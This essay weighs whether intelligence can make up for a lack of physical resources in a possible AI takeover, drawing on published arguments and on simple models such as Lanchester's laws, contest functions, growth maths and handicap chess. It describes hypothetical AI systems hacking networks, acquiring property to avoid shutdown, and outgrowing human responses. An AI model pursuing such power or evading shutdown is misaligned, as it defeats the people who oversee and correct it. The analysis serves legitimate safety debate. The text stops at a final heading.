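# Physical resources, intelligence and the possibility of AI takeover

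## The question and the two arguments behind it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people can no longer take it back. Much of the debate about it is over whether AI systems would come to have goals that set them against people. A separate dispute is over what a computer program could do to achieve such goals if it had them.

Sceptics argue that armies, factories and money decide conflicts, and that a clever program on a server has none of these. Their opponents reply that all three are products of intelligence, and that a capable AI could obtain them over networks. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, so a few terms need defining first.

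Intelligence here means the ability to model the world and choose effective actions, without counting the means one already holds. A driver who guesses which road will jam at five o'clock and turns off early shows intelligence, but having a car does not count towards it. Physical resources are the material means of acting: weapons, factories, energy, computers, robots and human labour. A baker's resources are the oven, flour, gas and an assistant's labour. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance, whatever it rests on. A landlord who evicts an unwilling tenant has power that rests on a contract and a court, and hardly at all on the landlord's own strength or intelligence.

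Other writers define intelligence differently. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, follows the AI researcher Shane Legg in defining it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An essay called *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* goes further and defines intelligence as whatever lets someone choose what happens in spite of active opposition. On that definition, an AI more intelligent than all of humanity wins automatically. But the definition already counts physical resources such as tanks as part of intelligence, so it can't help us learn whether intelligence could make up for a lack of them, a question the narrower meaning leaves open.

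Even in this narrow sense, intelligence covers more than book learning. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares say that by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, including an orator's charm and a soldier's aim. Salesmanship and political cunning also count as intelligence here.

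### The tank

An unarmed genius in an open field could do nothing in the next minute to stop a tank, even if she understood ballistics, metallurgy and the psychology of its crew better than anyone alive. Making her twice as intelligent would not help, because she would still have no weapon.

An AI system starts out worse off than she does, because she can at least run. The system has no hands, legs, money or weapons, and it does not own the machine it runs on. It also needs compute, meaning computer hardware and running time. People own the buildings that house the hardware, and people keep the electricity on. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes the villain of the usual takeover story as a mastermind so frail that it cannot perform any physical act without a machine or an accomplice. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organisation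 for robot safety and are not sceptics about AI, make much the same observation, writing that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands".

The objection is strong because it does not depend on AI being stupid or on progress stalling. On this view, however intelligent the machine is, its intelligence changes nothing in the field. But the objection leaves out how the tank got there.

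### Guns and trees

Yudkowsky takes up that omission in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the 2000s. He imagines an outside observer looking at early humans, soft creatures without the claws, armour or venom of other animals. The observer would have ruled out steel tools, since no animal excretes steel, no blades lay about in the grass and no body runs hot enough to melt metal. Editing DNA would have seemed even less plausible, because fingers are far too large. Humans went on to do both. Yudkowsky asks why an AI should need a programmer to build it a robot body before it can do anything interesting over the Internet. He writes that people object that "intelligence is no match for a gun" "as if guns had grown on trees", and ask where an AI would get money as if the first humans had found banknotes falling from the sky.

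He has in mind conversion, the process of turning cognitive work into resources, for example by earning, stealing, persuading or inventing. A student who tutors the neighbours' children in algebra for a year and buys a car with the fees has converted cognitive work into a physical resource.

The essay makes a good case that conversion can go much further than any observer at the start would have believed. It makes a weaker case about any particular mind, such as the woman in the field, because humanity as a whole did the converting, over thousands of years, and had fingers from the beginning. Making the gun took iron ore, charcoal and a smith's labor as well as the idea.

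Yudkowsky says that money exists because people go on believing in it, and that bees will not sell honey for an electronic funds transfer. This makes money unusually easy for a program to handle, since it has no weight and can be sent electronically. But it also makes the holder dependent on other people, since a bank can freeze an account and a seller can refuse to deliver.

### What a network connection offers

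The practical half of the reply addresses the machine's lack of fingers. MIRI's FAQ lists what a superintelligent machine, one far smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, could do with an Internet connection: break into vulnerable networks, take over their computers for more computing power, reach mobile machines connected to those networks, use them to build more machines, and manipulate people better than people manipulate each other. It would not have to start with stone and ore, because humans have already built the factories and connected many of them to the Internet.

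*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 primer for lay readers, handles this point more carefully because it starts by granting the objection. Humans keep lions in zoos, but a single human dropped among a pack of lions, with nothing to build tools from, "is going to get ripped to shreds". The primer answers that a machine would arrive in the middle of human civilisation, where it could use existing technology and influence people. Its example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the new currency and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it.

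Nakamoto's fortune is an excellent illustration of conversion over a network, but it is poor evidence of how often conversion works, since Nakamoto is one winner among a great many people who have posted ingenious designs to forums. The fortune also depended on strangers deciding, over years, that the currency was worth having.

The starting point of the argument has become less exotic since then. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an account. Suppose someone wants a weekend in Lisbon. An agent can compare the flights, fill in the forms and pay with that person's card, and at the end of it a human body has crossed a continent on the strength of some typing. (The card, admittedly, was a gift.)

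Another reply to the claim that a body is essential is that human dictators change the world by giving orders, not with their own bodies. *Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of ways in which an AI without a body might act, credits this argument to Karl von Wendt. That is true of dictators, but it leaves open why anyone would obey an AI. A dictator begins with police, an office and subjects who are used to him.

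Elkus argues that power obtained through other people is unreliable, even for masterminds. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution, especially because of other people. He complains that in takeover stories only the humans suffer from friction, while the machine's accomplices never lie to it, cheat it or misunderstand their instructions. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have already stolen huge sums and blackmailed people without leaving the Internet, and he does not dispute it. He also does not claim that friction decisively refutes the takeover stories.

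### Three questions that get run together

By this stage the two sides are often answering different questions. There are three:

1. At a given moment, with everyone's holdings fixed, do resources or intelligence matter more?
2. Over a long period, in which holdings can change, which of them matters more?
3. How fast can intelligence turn into resources?

If a penniless medical student and a dull heir want the same flat this evening, the heir gets it. In thirty years, the student may be the richer of the two. But whether she can pay the rent on Friday depends on how soon someone will pay her for what she knows.

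The tank objection is about a given moment, and it is correct in extreme cases. Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, is one way to study less extreme cases. Yudkowsky's line about guns and trees, however, is about a long period, and his story begins five million years ago. MIRI's FAQ says human dominance arrived in "the blink of an eye", but adds that the timescale is evolutionary, so the "blink" could be longer than recorded history.

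The tank and tree examples are compatible. The disagreement is about speed, which is what the network argument addresses: existing computers, accounts and machines would let an AI turn intelligence into physical resources faster. The FAQ says everything on its list would happen "at a speed much faster than humans can respond to", but it doesn't estimate how long any item would take.

Some of the best sceptical arguments are also about speed. *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues that humanity already has more combined brainpower than ever before and that the bottleneck is the material world: a smart machine may design a better mousetrap, but somebody still has to make it. West Point's Modern War Institute makes a similar point about weapons: an AI could design them very quickly, but laboratories would still have to test the materials and factories would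 have to produce the weapons. Both arguments suggest that turning intelligence into physical resources by inventing and building things would be slow. They are much weaker against theft or persuasion, which can transfer resources that already exist. A stolen password can be used in seconds, while a shipyard takes years to build, so any answer about speed has to specify the kind of resource.

Speed also matters relative to what everyone else is doing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An AI system would need to gain such a lead before people noticed and cut it off, and those people have intelligence, factories and AI systems of their own.

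### The exchange from the 2000s to 2026

An early version of the objection was literally about hands. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, argued that human development had involved far more than intellect, since people can also manipulate things with their hands, and he did not see how machines would close the gap. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the forum LessWrong, records his remark with a one-line reply that robotics was also making strong progress. This reply concedes more than Yudkowsky did, since it implies that machines need hands and will get them.

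Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014, and critics disputed the link between intelligence and power. In a review that an online reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported that the journalist Timothy B. Lee had given five reasons in Vox why machines would not rule the world.

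Later replies depended less on genius. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, assumes AI systems that are only as capable as people working remotely from a computer. Using a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the compute needed to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to some 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and recruit human allies. He admits that people could make this harder by switching off the servers, so in his scenario the AIs look early on for property where they would be safe from shutdown.

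Karnofsky in effect accepts the sceptics' premise, because the AIs in his scenario win by coming to "out-number and out-resource" humans. The remaining dispute is whether AIs could reach that point. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguished a sudden seizure of power from a gradual build-up, and Elkus published his essay on friction a year later.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. Its online resources for Chapter 6 list "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?" among the questions the chapter answers, so they evidently still expected readers to ask it. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a response in Understanding AI, the newsletter Lee had since founded, divides Yudkowsky's case into three steps, with "a lot of power over the physical world" as a separate step from building superhuman intelligence.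 It also describes people who think such intelligence is far off as too complacent. A reader can now expect very capable machines fairly soon and still doubt that they would take over.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that gets large numbers of people to cooperate. His version of the doubt hardly mentions weapons.

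## What definitions and simple models of conflict can show

A conversation about the definition of intelligence led Patel to distinguish it from power. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In his May 2026 essay, Patel accepts the point and adds that, by this definition, nobody who ever lived was more intelligent than Stalin.

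A bigger problem than the odd ranking is that the more intelligent side wins automatically, as it does under the definition in the essay on the slightly unbeatable opponent.

A defender of the definition can point to the words "a wide range". Stalin got his way in one setting, where he had a party and a secret police. He would have achieved much less alone in a Peruvian fishing village. This is a fair answer, but it measures Stalin only after taking away everything he held, which turns the broad definition into the narrow one.

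Patel also tries defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. The most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, and he suspects extreme power may be less closely related to it than to height. But this definition leaves out salesmanship and political cunning, so the fact that physicists don't run the world isn't evidence about whether those skills bring power. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he doubts that training AI systems on coding and other commercially valuable tasks gives them much of what brings people power.

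### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern people differ little in biology from their remote ancestors but, unlike them, can alter the climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology.

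Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the fear of AI as a two-step chain in which rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping capable systems from becoming powerful, and so concentrate on alignment, the attempt to ensure that powerful systems do not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power, and they suggest audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access its task requires. Kapoor argued similarly on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

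An AI bookkeeper that can only read one company's ledger may understand the firm's finances better than the directors do, but it can't pay itself any money. If it is capable enough to find a flaw in its permissions, however, it can use that flaw to gain more access. Distinguishing capability from power therefore helps describe the problem, but it doesn't tell us how long a capable system would remain without power.

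In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens asks where technology came from if not from intelligence. The blogger also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI, arguing that it is true by definition because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. The objection is right about the comparison, but people with good AI tools could still be a serious opponent for an AI acting alone.

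Narrower definitions of intelligence also don't remove the practical worry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes intelligent agency as "an extremely powerful force" and creating agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire". One can hold that view without equating intelligence with power. A commenter on Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the worry more concrete by imagining thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI working towards a shared goal, with a physicist's understanding of the world and a politician's feel for people. Calling this "capability" instead of "intelligence" wouldn't make the copies any easier to stop, and how much they could achieve is a quantitative question that a definition can't settle.

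### Charlotte and David

Grace separates two claims that are often conflated in arguments about takeover. She imagines two parties, Charlotte and David. The first claim is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have a greater share later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David now, she will have a greater share of control later even if David starts with more control, meaning more of the other resources. Grace calls both claims questionable. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh them all.

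Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent and David has more resources. If control brings more control, David's lead should grow, but if intelligence beats resources, Charlotte should overcome it. An AI that started with few resources and gradually took over would need intelligence to beat resources until it caught up. Only after that would it help the AI if control brought more control.

Having more control leads to a growing share of control only if it brings a higher rate of return. If Charlotte has more savings than David and both earn 5 percent a year, both get richer but their shares never change. For Charlotte's share to grow, her larger savings must earn her a better rate, perhaps through bulk discounts or better lobbyists, and David must not find allies who want to reduce her advantage.

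Starting with a larger army doesn't always matter, even in a model of armed conflict. *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts* (2022) sorts simulated conflicts between two groups by the model's parameter values. For some values, the armies' starting sizes affect the result. For others, the fighting can settle into a stalemate, and for others still, one group is certain to win. The certain winner is a group whose army would be large compared with its rival's if there were no conflict, so in these cases the ability to keep raising troops matters more than starting size.

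Charlotte's intelligence can overcome David's greater resources only if she turns her thinking into resources faster than he adds to his, and can keep what she gains. David must also fail to use his wealth against her. He could sue her, lock her out or hire someone as clever as she is. As oliviahelens remarks, powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists.

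The amount of intelligence also matters. Grace writes that AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also applies the whole argument for AI risk to corporations, which pursue goals and do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally regard them as a threat to human existence. Perhaps this is because they consist of humans, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough. If so, Grace says, anyone making the argument about AI has to identify those differences and show that they matter.

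Simple models can show how large Charlotte's advantage would have to be. The numbers below are illustrations chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates of what any AI system could do.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, M. Osipov and Frederick Lanchester independently worked out equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let $A$ be the number of fighters on the smaller side and $B$ the number on the larger side. Let $a$ be the effectiveness of each fighter on the smaller side, meaning the number of opponents that one fighter puts out of action per hour, and let $b$ be the same for the larger side. If everyone can shoot at everyone else, each side's losses depend on how many people are shooting at it:

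$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Here $t$ is time, and $dA/dt$ is the rate at which the smaller side's numbers change. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. The smaller side therefore wins only if

$$aA^2 > bB^2$$

This is Lanchester's square law. If the larger side has ten times as many fighters, $B^2$ is 100 times $A^2$, so each fighter on the smaller side must be more than 100 times as effective to win. The numerical advantage is squared because the larger side fires more shots and also has more people to absorb return fire.

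The results can be very lopsided. If 1,000 fighters meet 100 equally effective ones, the larger side wipes out the smaller and loses about 5 people. If each of the 100 is fifty times as effective as an opponent, the larger side still wins, but it loses about 290.

Lanchester's linear law covers battles that consist of duels, such as two lines of soldiers fighting with spears. The larger army's extra soldiers have to wait for an opponent and can't gang up on anyone. Here $aA - bB$ stays constant, and a side facing ten times its number needs only a little over 10 times the effectiveness per fighter. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* draws the same contrast for animals that fight in groups, where individual ability may be the key factor in a series of duels, but group size can have a disproportionate effect when several animals attack one. Some analysts of modern warfare use an exponent of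 1.5, between the two laws, which would require about 32 times the effectiveness.

The form of the battle thus changes the requirement from 10 to 100, and a clever commander can influence the form. Suppose the hundred fighters catch the thousand in ten separate groups of 100 and fight the groups one after another. Even under the square law, each group uses up only $b \times 100^2$ of the smaller side's strength, and the ten groups together use up $10b \times 100^2$. The hundred therefore need a little over 10 times the effectiveness, instead of 100. Fighting the groups separately helps the hundred as much here as a tenfold improvement in their aim, but the plan fails if the groups see what is happening and join up.

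Greater effectiveness does not help a side that has no fighters, because if $A$ is zero, then $aA^2$ is zero however large $a$ becomes. The unarmed genius facing the tank is in this position. In these equations, an AI system's effectiveness would matter only if it controlled some people or machines.

The equations also describe only one kind of conflict. They assume that both sides fight until one has nobody left, that no reinforcements arrive and that each fighter can put only one opponent out of action at a time, which rules out machine guns and nuclear weapons. However well they fit real battles, they have little to do with a thief who already knows the password, because ten times as many guards at the front door would not keep him out.

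### Odds of winning

In Lanchester's equations, the side with the larger total fighting strength always wins. Economists often prefer a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from what both sides put into the contest. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) gives the basic condition that a player's extra effort never lowers their own chance of winning and an opponent's extra effort never raises it.

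Many formulas satisfy this condition. In the well-known Tullock version, the chance depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources and on an exponent. Adding effectiveness to it gives

$$p = \frac{(eR)^m}{(eR)^m + (fS)^m}$$

where $p$ is the smaller side's chance of winning, $R$ is its resources and $e$ is its effectiveness per unit of resources. $S$ and $f$ are the rival's resources and effectiveness. The exponent $m$ sets how strongly an advantage affects the outcome.

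Suppose the smaller side has a thousandth of the rival's resources but uses each unit ten times as effectively. Then $eR$ is a hundredth of $fS$. The smaller side's chance of winning is 1 in 101 (about 1 percent) with an exponent of 1, and 1 in 10,001 (about 0.01 percent) with an exponent of 2. The table adds other cases with the same resource ratio.

| Exponent $m$ | 10 times the effectiveness | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
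|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding". These names fit when the formula includes only resources. When it also includes effectiveness, a high exponent favours the side with the larger product of resources and effectiveness, which can be the side with fewer resources.

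The middle column follows from the assumption that resources and effectiveness multiply, so a thousandfold advantage in one always cancels a thousandfold disadvantage in the other. Real tasks need not work like that. Some require a minimum amount of physical resources regardless of skill, as baking a loaf requires an oven however good the baker is.

The choice of formula also matters most for a side that has almost nothing. According to *New contest success functions* (2014), the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived two families of these functions from different principles in 1996. In one family, the chances of winning depend only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so a side with nothing has no chance against a side with something. In the other, they depend only on the difference. In the simplest version of that family, a side with zero units facing a side with three still wins about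 5 percent of the time.

It is hard to tell from data which formula is right. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) shows four ways to derive the family that includes Tullock's version, but also discusses the difficulty of estimating such functions from real contests. One problem is that people's effort depends partly on how they judge their chances. A football club that expects to lose may rest its best players, and the result will then make the club look weaker than it is.

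Luck can help the weaker side a good deal. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) considers contests that mix a success function with a fair coin toss. If the coin decided one contest in ten and the success function decided the rest, a side with a 1 percent chance under the success function would win about 6 percent of the time overall, mostly because of the coin.

Repeated attempts help even more. A side with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 1 percent. This matters for an AI that could try many schemes at once. But the calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves the next one as likely to work as before, which would be false if the first failure led people to shut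 down the servers the AI runs on.

The smaller side may also be able to choose where to compete. In Colonel Blotto games, two players divide their forces among several contests, and in the basic version the player who commits more to a contest wins all of it. Suppose a defender spreads 1,000 units evenly over 100 sites, 10 at each. An attacker with 100 units can put 11 at each of nine sites and win all nine. Those nine sites could be enough if one of them holds the passwords to the others. But if the defender learns which sites the attacker has chosen, it can move a few more units to each and win them back. The rule that the larger force takes everything is also an assumption. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that market competitors can split a prize, and that reputation, quality and earlier investment can affect who gets it.

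An AI system deciding whether to try to take over would care whether its chance of success was 1 percent or 99 percent. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that the systems could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, their choice becomes much more complicated. In the table, an AI with 10,000 times the effectiveness might have good reason to attack, while one with ten times might do better to keep working for people or to wait until it had more resources.

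### Twenty doublings

Waiting brings in growth. Let $R$ be the smaller side's resources, $S$ its rival's and $d$ the time the smaller side takes to double what it has. If the rival stands still, the time $T$ needed to catch up is

$$T = d \log_2\left(\frac{S}{R}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from $R$ to $S$. Twenty doublings multiply a starting amount by 1,048,576, so a side with a millionth of its rival's resources needs about 20 to catch up. That takes about 20 months at one doubling a month, or about 20 years at one doubling a year.

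In the long run, the growth rate matters far more than the starting amount, unless that amount is zero. Starting with ten times as much saves only three or four doublings, while doubling twice as fast halves the time needed to reach any given level. This is the part of the mathematics that best supports Yudkowsky's story about early humans.

The result depends on the growth rate staying constant for all 20 doublings, but things that grow quickly when small often slow down. Someone who doubles their money by reselling concert tickets, for example, soon runs out of tickets. The result also depends on intelligence setting the growth rate. Grace thinks it plausible that AI systems will not receive wages, because they don't need them as a reason to work, and that the proceeds of their work will go to their owners. An AI in that position could do a lot of valuable work without its own resources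 growing at all. She also warns against treating a feedback loop as proof of an explosion, because technology already helps to improve technology, and what matters is how fast the loop runs. Estimating that speed for factories and robots requires evidence about industry, which the formula doesn't provide.

The rival may be growing as well. If $D$ is the rival's doubling time, the formula becomes

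$$T = \frac{\log_2(S/R)}{1/d - 1/D}$$

If the rival doubles its resources every two years, a smaller side that doubles every month catches up in about 21 months, only slightly later than if the rival's resources stayed fixed. A smaller side that doubles every year takes about 40 years, twice as long as it would if the rival's resources stayed fixed. If both sides double every year, the smaller side never catches up.

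Exponential growth can also leave people little time to react. A side that starts with a millionth of what its rival has will still have only about a thousandth after ten monthly doublings. If the rival doesn't notice the newcomer until it reaches 1 percent of the rival's size, fewer than seven doublings remain before the two are equal. That would leave almost seven years to respond if the newcomer doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month.

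But people could find and stop the newcomer at any time while it grows. If they had a 10 percent chance of doing so each year, a newcomer that doubled monthly would have about an 84 percent chance of lasting the 20 months it needs, while one that doubled yearly would have about a 12 percent chance of lasting the 20 years it needs. Slow growth gives opponents more chances to act, so a small difference in how quickly people discover newcomers could matter as much as a large difference in intelligence.

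### How high effectiveness can go

Each of the three models lets the smaller side make up for a lack of resources if it is effective enough or grows fast enough. The formulas set no limit on effectiveness or growth, though there may well be limits in practice. Grace uses "headroom" to mean how much better than humans it is possible to do at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because good players already play it perfectly. Designers may keep improving forks, but Grace guesses that forks are already 95 percent as good as they could be, which leaves very little headroom.

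Headroom limits effectiveness. If people already achieve 95 percent of the best possible result, nobody can do more than about 1.05 times as well. If they achieve 20 percent, the limit is 5 times. Under Lanchester's linear law, a side five times as effective as its opponent could match five times its own numbers. Under the square law, it could match only about 2.2 times its numbers, since 2.2 squared is about 5. The factor of 100 required in the earlier example would be out of reach.

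Grace mentions that there is much more room to improve on human performance in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck and in tasks that people do by clumsy methods. People could probably have predicted that machines would beat humans at arithmetic, since humans can hold only a few digits in their heads. In a competition, being slightly better than the opponent can be enough, and there may always be room for that. But Grace points out that if both sides keep improving, much better advertisements may soon meet much more resistant customers. She guesses that AI has a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

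Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to far outperform humans in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

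In reply, oliviahelens cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models do better than the median member of the public, trail the best human forecasters by about 20 percent, and are projected to match them by mid-2027. The post also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates when it could tailor its arguments to the person. The forecasting figures are real evidence against the prediction. The debates are weaker evidence, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized earlier tests for this, since the most that people gave up in them was something like a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

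Some limits on prediction come from physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so was uncertain of nothing. No real mind could come close, because in chaotic systems tiny errors in the first measurement grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the historical averages for the same place.

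Greater intelligence and better instruments bring steeply diminishing returns in this kind of forecasting. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. The same logarithmic relationship helped the side with fewer resources in the growth model, where starting with a thousandth as much put it only ten doublings behind, but in forecasting it limits how much the more intelligent side can gain.

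Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. People can't forecast next month's rain, but they can keep their houses dry by building roofs. Nobody can predict a pinball's path through a long series of bounces, but a good player can keep the ball in play by constantly watching and correcting. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, an AI would have trouble with a plan that had to run for years through thousands of people's decisions without adjustment. Chaos would interfere much less with a fraud that needs one clerk to make one payment this afternoon.

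### When the rival reacts

The calculations above treat the rival's effectiveness as fixed. Grace doubts that this is the right comparison, because an advanced AI would face humans with the best tools available at the time, and those tools improve along with AI. In the contest formula, $f$ then rises as well as $e$. If the rival's tools are as good as the attacker's, the tenfold advantage disappears, and a side with a thousandth of the resources has about a 0.1 percent chance of winning at an exponent of 1.

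An AI that acts for itself might keep some advantages over a person with a tool. Grace compares people who can multiply quickly in their heads with people who need a calculator. Mental arithmetic helps with small, frequent decisions such as finding the cheapest groceries. It makes little difference to a large decision like buying a house, because getting out a calculator adds almost nothing to the time the decision takes. She therefore expects an independent AI's advantages to matter most in brief, fast exchanges. A cyberattack that is over in seconds might be one, whereas building an arms factory would give people plenty of time to consult their tools.

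But this reply assumes the tools work for the people who use them. Grace also notes that people don't understand AI systems well enough to be clear about what the systems value or how they will behave in a given case. If the systems defending a bank's network helped the attacker, the rival's effectiveness would fall, and the computers those systems control would move from $S$ to $R$.

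## Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

Lanchester's equations and the contest formula both need a figure for each side's effectiveness, which nobody can reliably measure in a war or a business. Chess has a good measure of skill, the Elo rating. It also has an old custom called odds, in which the stronger player starts without certain pieces. A player who gives queen odds, for example, starts without a queen, the most powerful piece.

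Handicap chess is close to a controlled experiment on how far skill can make up for having fewer pieces. An experimenter can remove one rook, keep the other starting conditions the same and play fifty games, which nobody can do with a war.

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a game. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

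$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} = \frac{10^{R_A/400}}{10^{R_A/400}+10^{R_B/400}}$$

The version on the right is the Tullock formula with an exponent of 1 and $10^{R/400}$ in place of the product of resources and effectiveness. Each 400 points multiplies a player's strength by ten, and a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent. A handicap equal to 600 points therefore divides a player's strength by about 32.

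### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any human, would have to give up before he could beat it. He puts his own Elo rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a chess master, 2853 for Magnus Carlsen (the top human player) and an estimated 3549 for Stockfish 14. Under the Elo formula, he would have one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces.

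With queen odds he won his first game and lost only one game in ten. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, he won two games out of four. With rook odds he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and he needed another 30 or so to win one, a success rate of about 2 percent. The samples are small, especially the four games without the bishops, but the difference between 90 percent and one in a million is too big to be luck.

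He tried to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. Chess players value a pawn at roughly 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Not counting the kings, titotal started with 39 points and Stockfish, without its queen, started with 30, so he had 30 percent more material. Once both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, he had 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50 percent more. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

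By the standard point values, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal did far worse with rook odds than with two-bishop odds. He explains that a rook starts shut in a corner and is most useful late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material. By the time his extra rook could move freely, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Extra resources help only if their owner can use them in time.

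The extra queen also helped titotal because he knew roughly how to use it. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says handicaps are worth more between better players. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could start without a knight against students rated about 1800 and break even, which makes the knight worth about 600 rating points. A player rated 1100 could break even without a knight only against a player rated 900. Between eight-year-olds, Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because both children will soon leave bigger pieces where the other can take them.

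A 2022 experiment with engines suggests the opposite, because starting without the same pieces lowered an engine's rating less if it searched deeply than if it searched only a few moves ahead. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, had Stockfish 11 play against itself at 20 search depths, from 1 to 20 moves ahead. At each depth, it played with a full army and with 20 different sets of pieces missing, from a single pawn up to a queen, bishop and knight together. Every pair of the resulting 420 versions played 18 games.

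The two findings may be compatible. Kaufman described a strong player against a much weaker one, whereas Hintze calculated ratings only from matches between versions within 400 points of each other. Versions that search deeply also draw more often, which Hintze thinks may explain part of the result. And a shallow search, unlike a child, rarely loses its queen for nothing. Hintze's paper has not been peer reviewed, and the first set of ratings ran from about −2500 to 5000 before he fitted curves to make them realistic. He calls the results "a well-informed hypothesis and not the final answer".

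Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to an amateur who can't expect to beat a grandmaster. In reply, titotal argues that an amateur can expect to win if he has an extra queen. He concludes that people might have an enormous advantage in resources if they caught a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. He adds that the AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its server farm. He doesn't claim to know what would count as a queen in such a conflict, only that it would have to be a far greater advantage than having 30 percent more people, because generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered.

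### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

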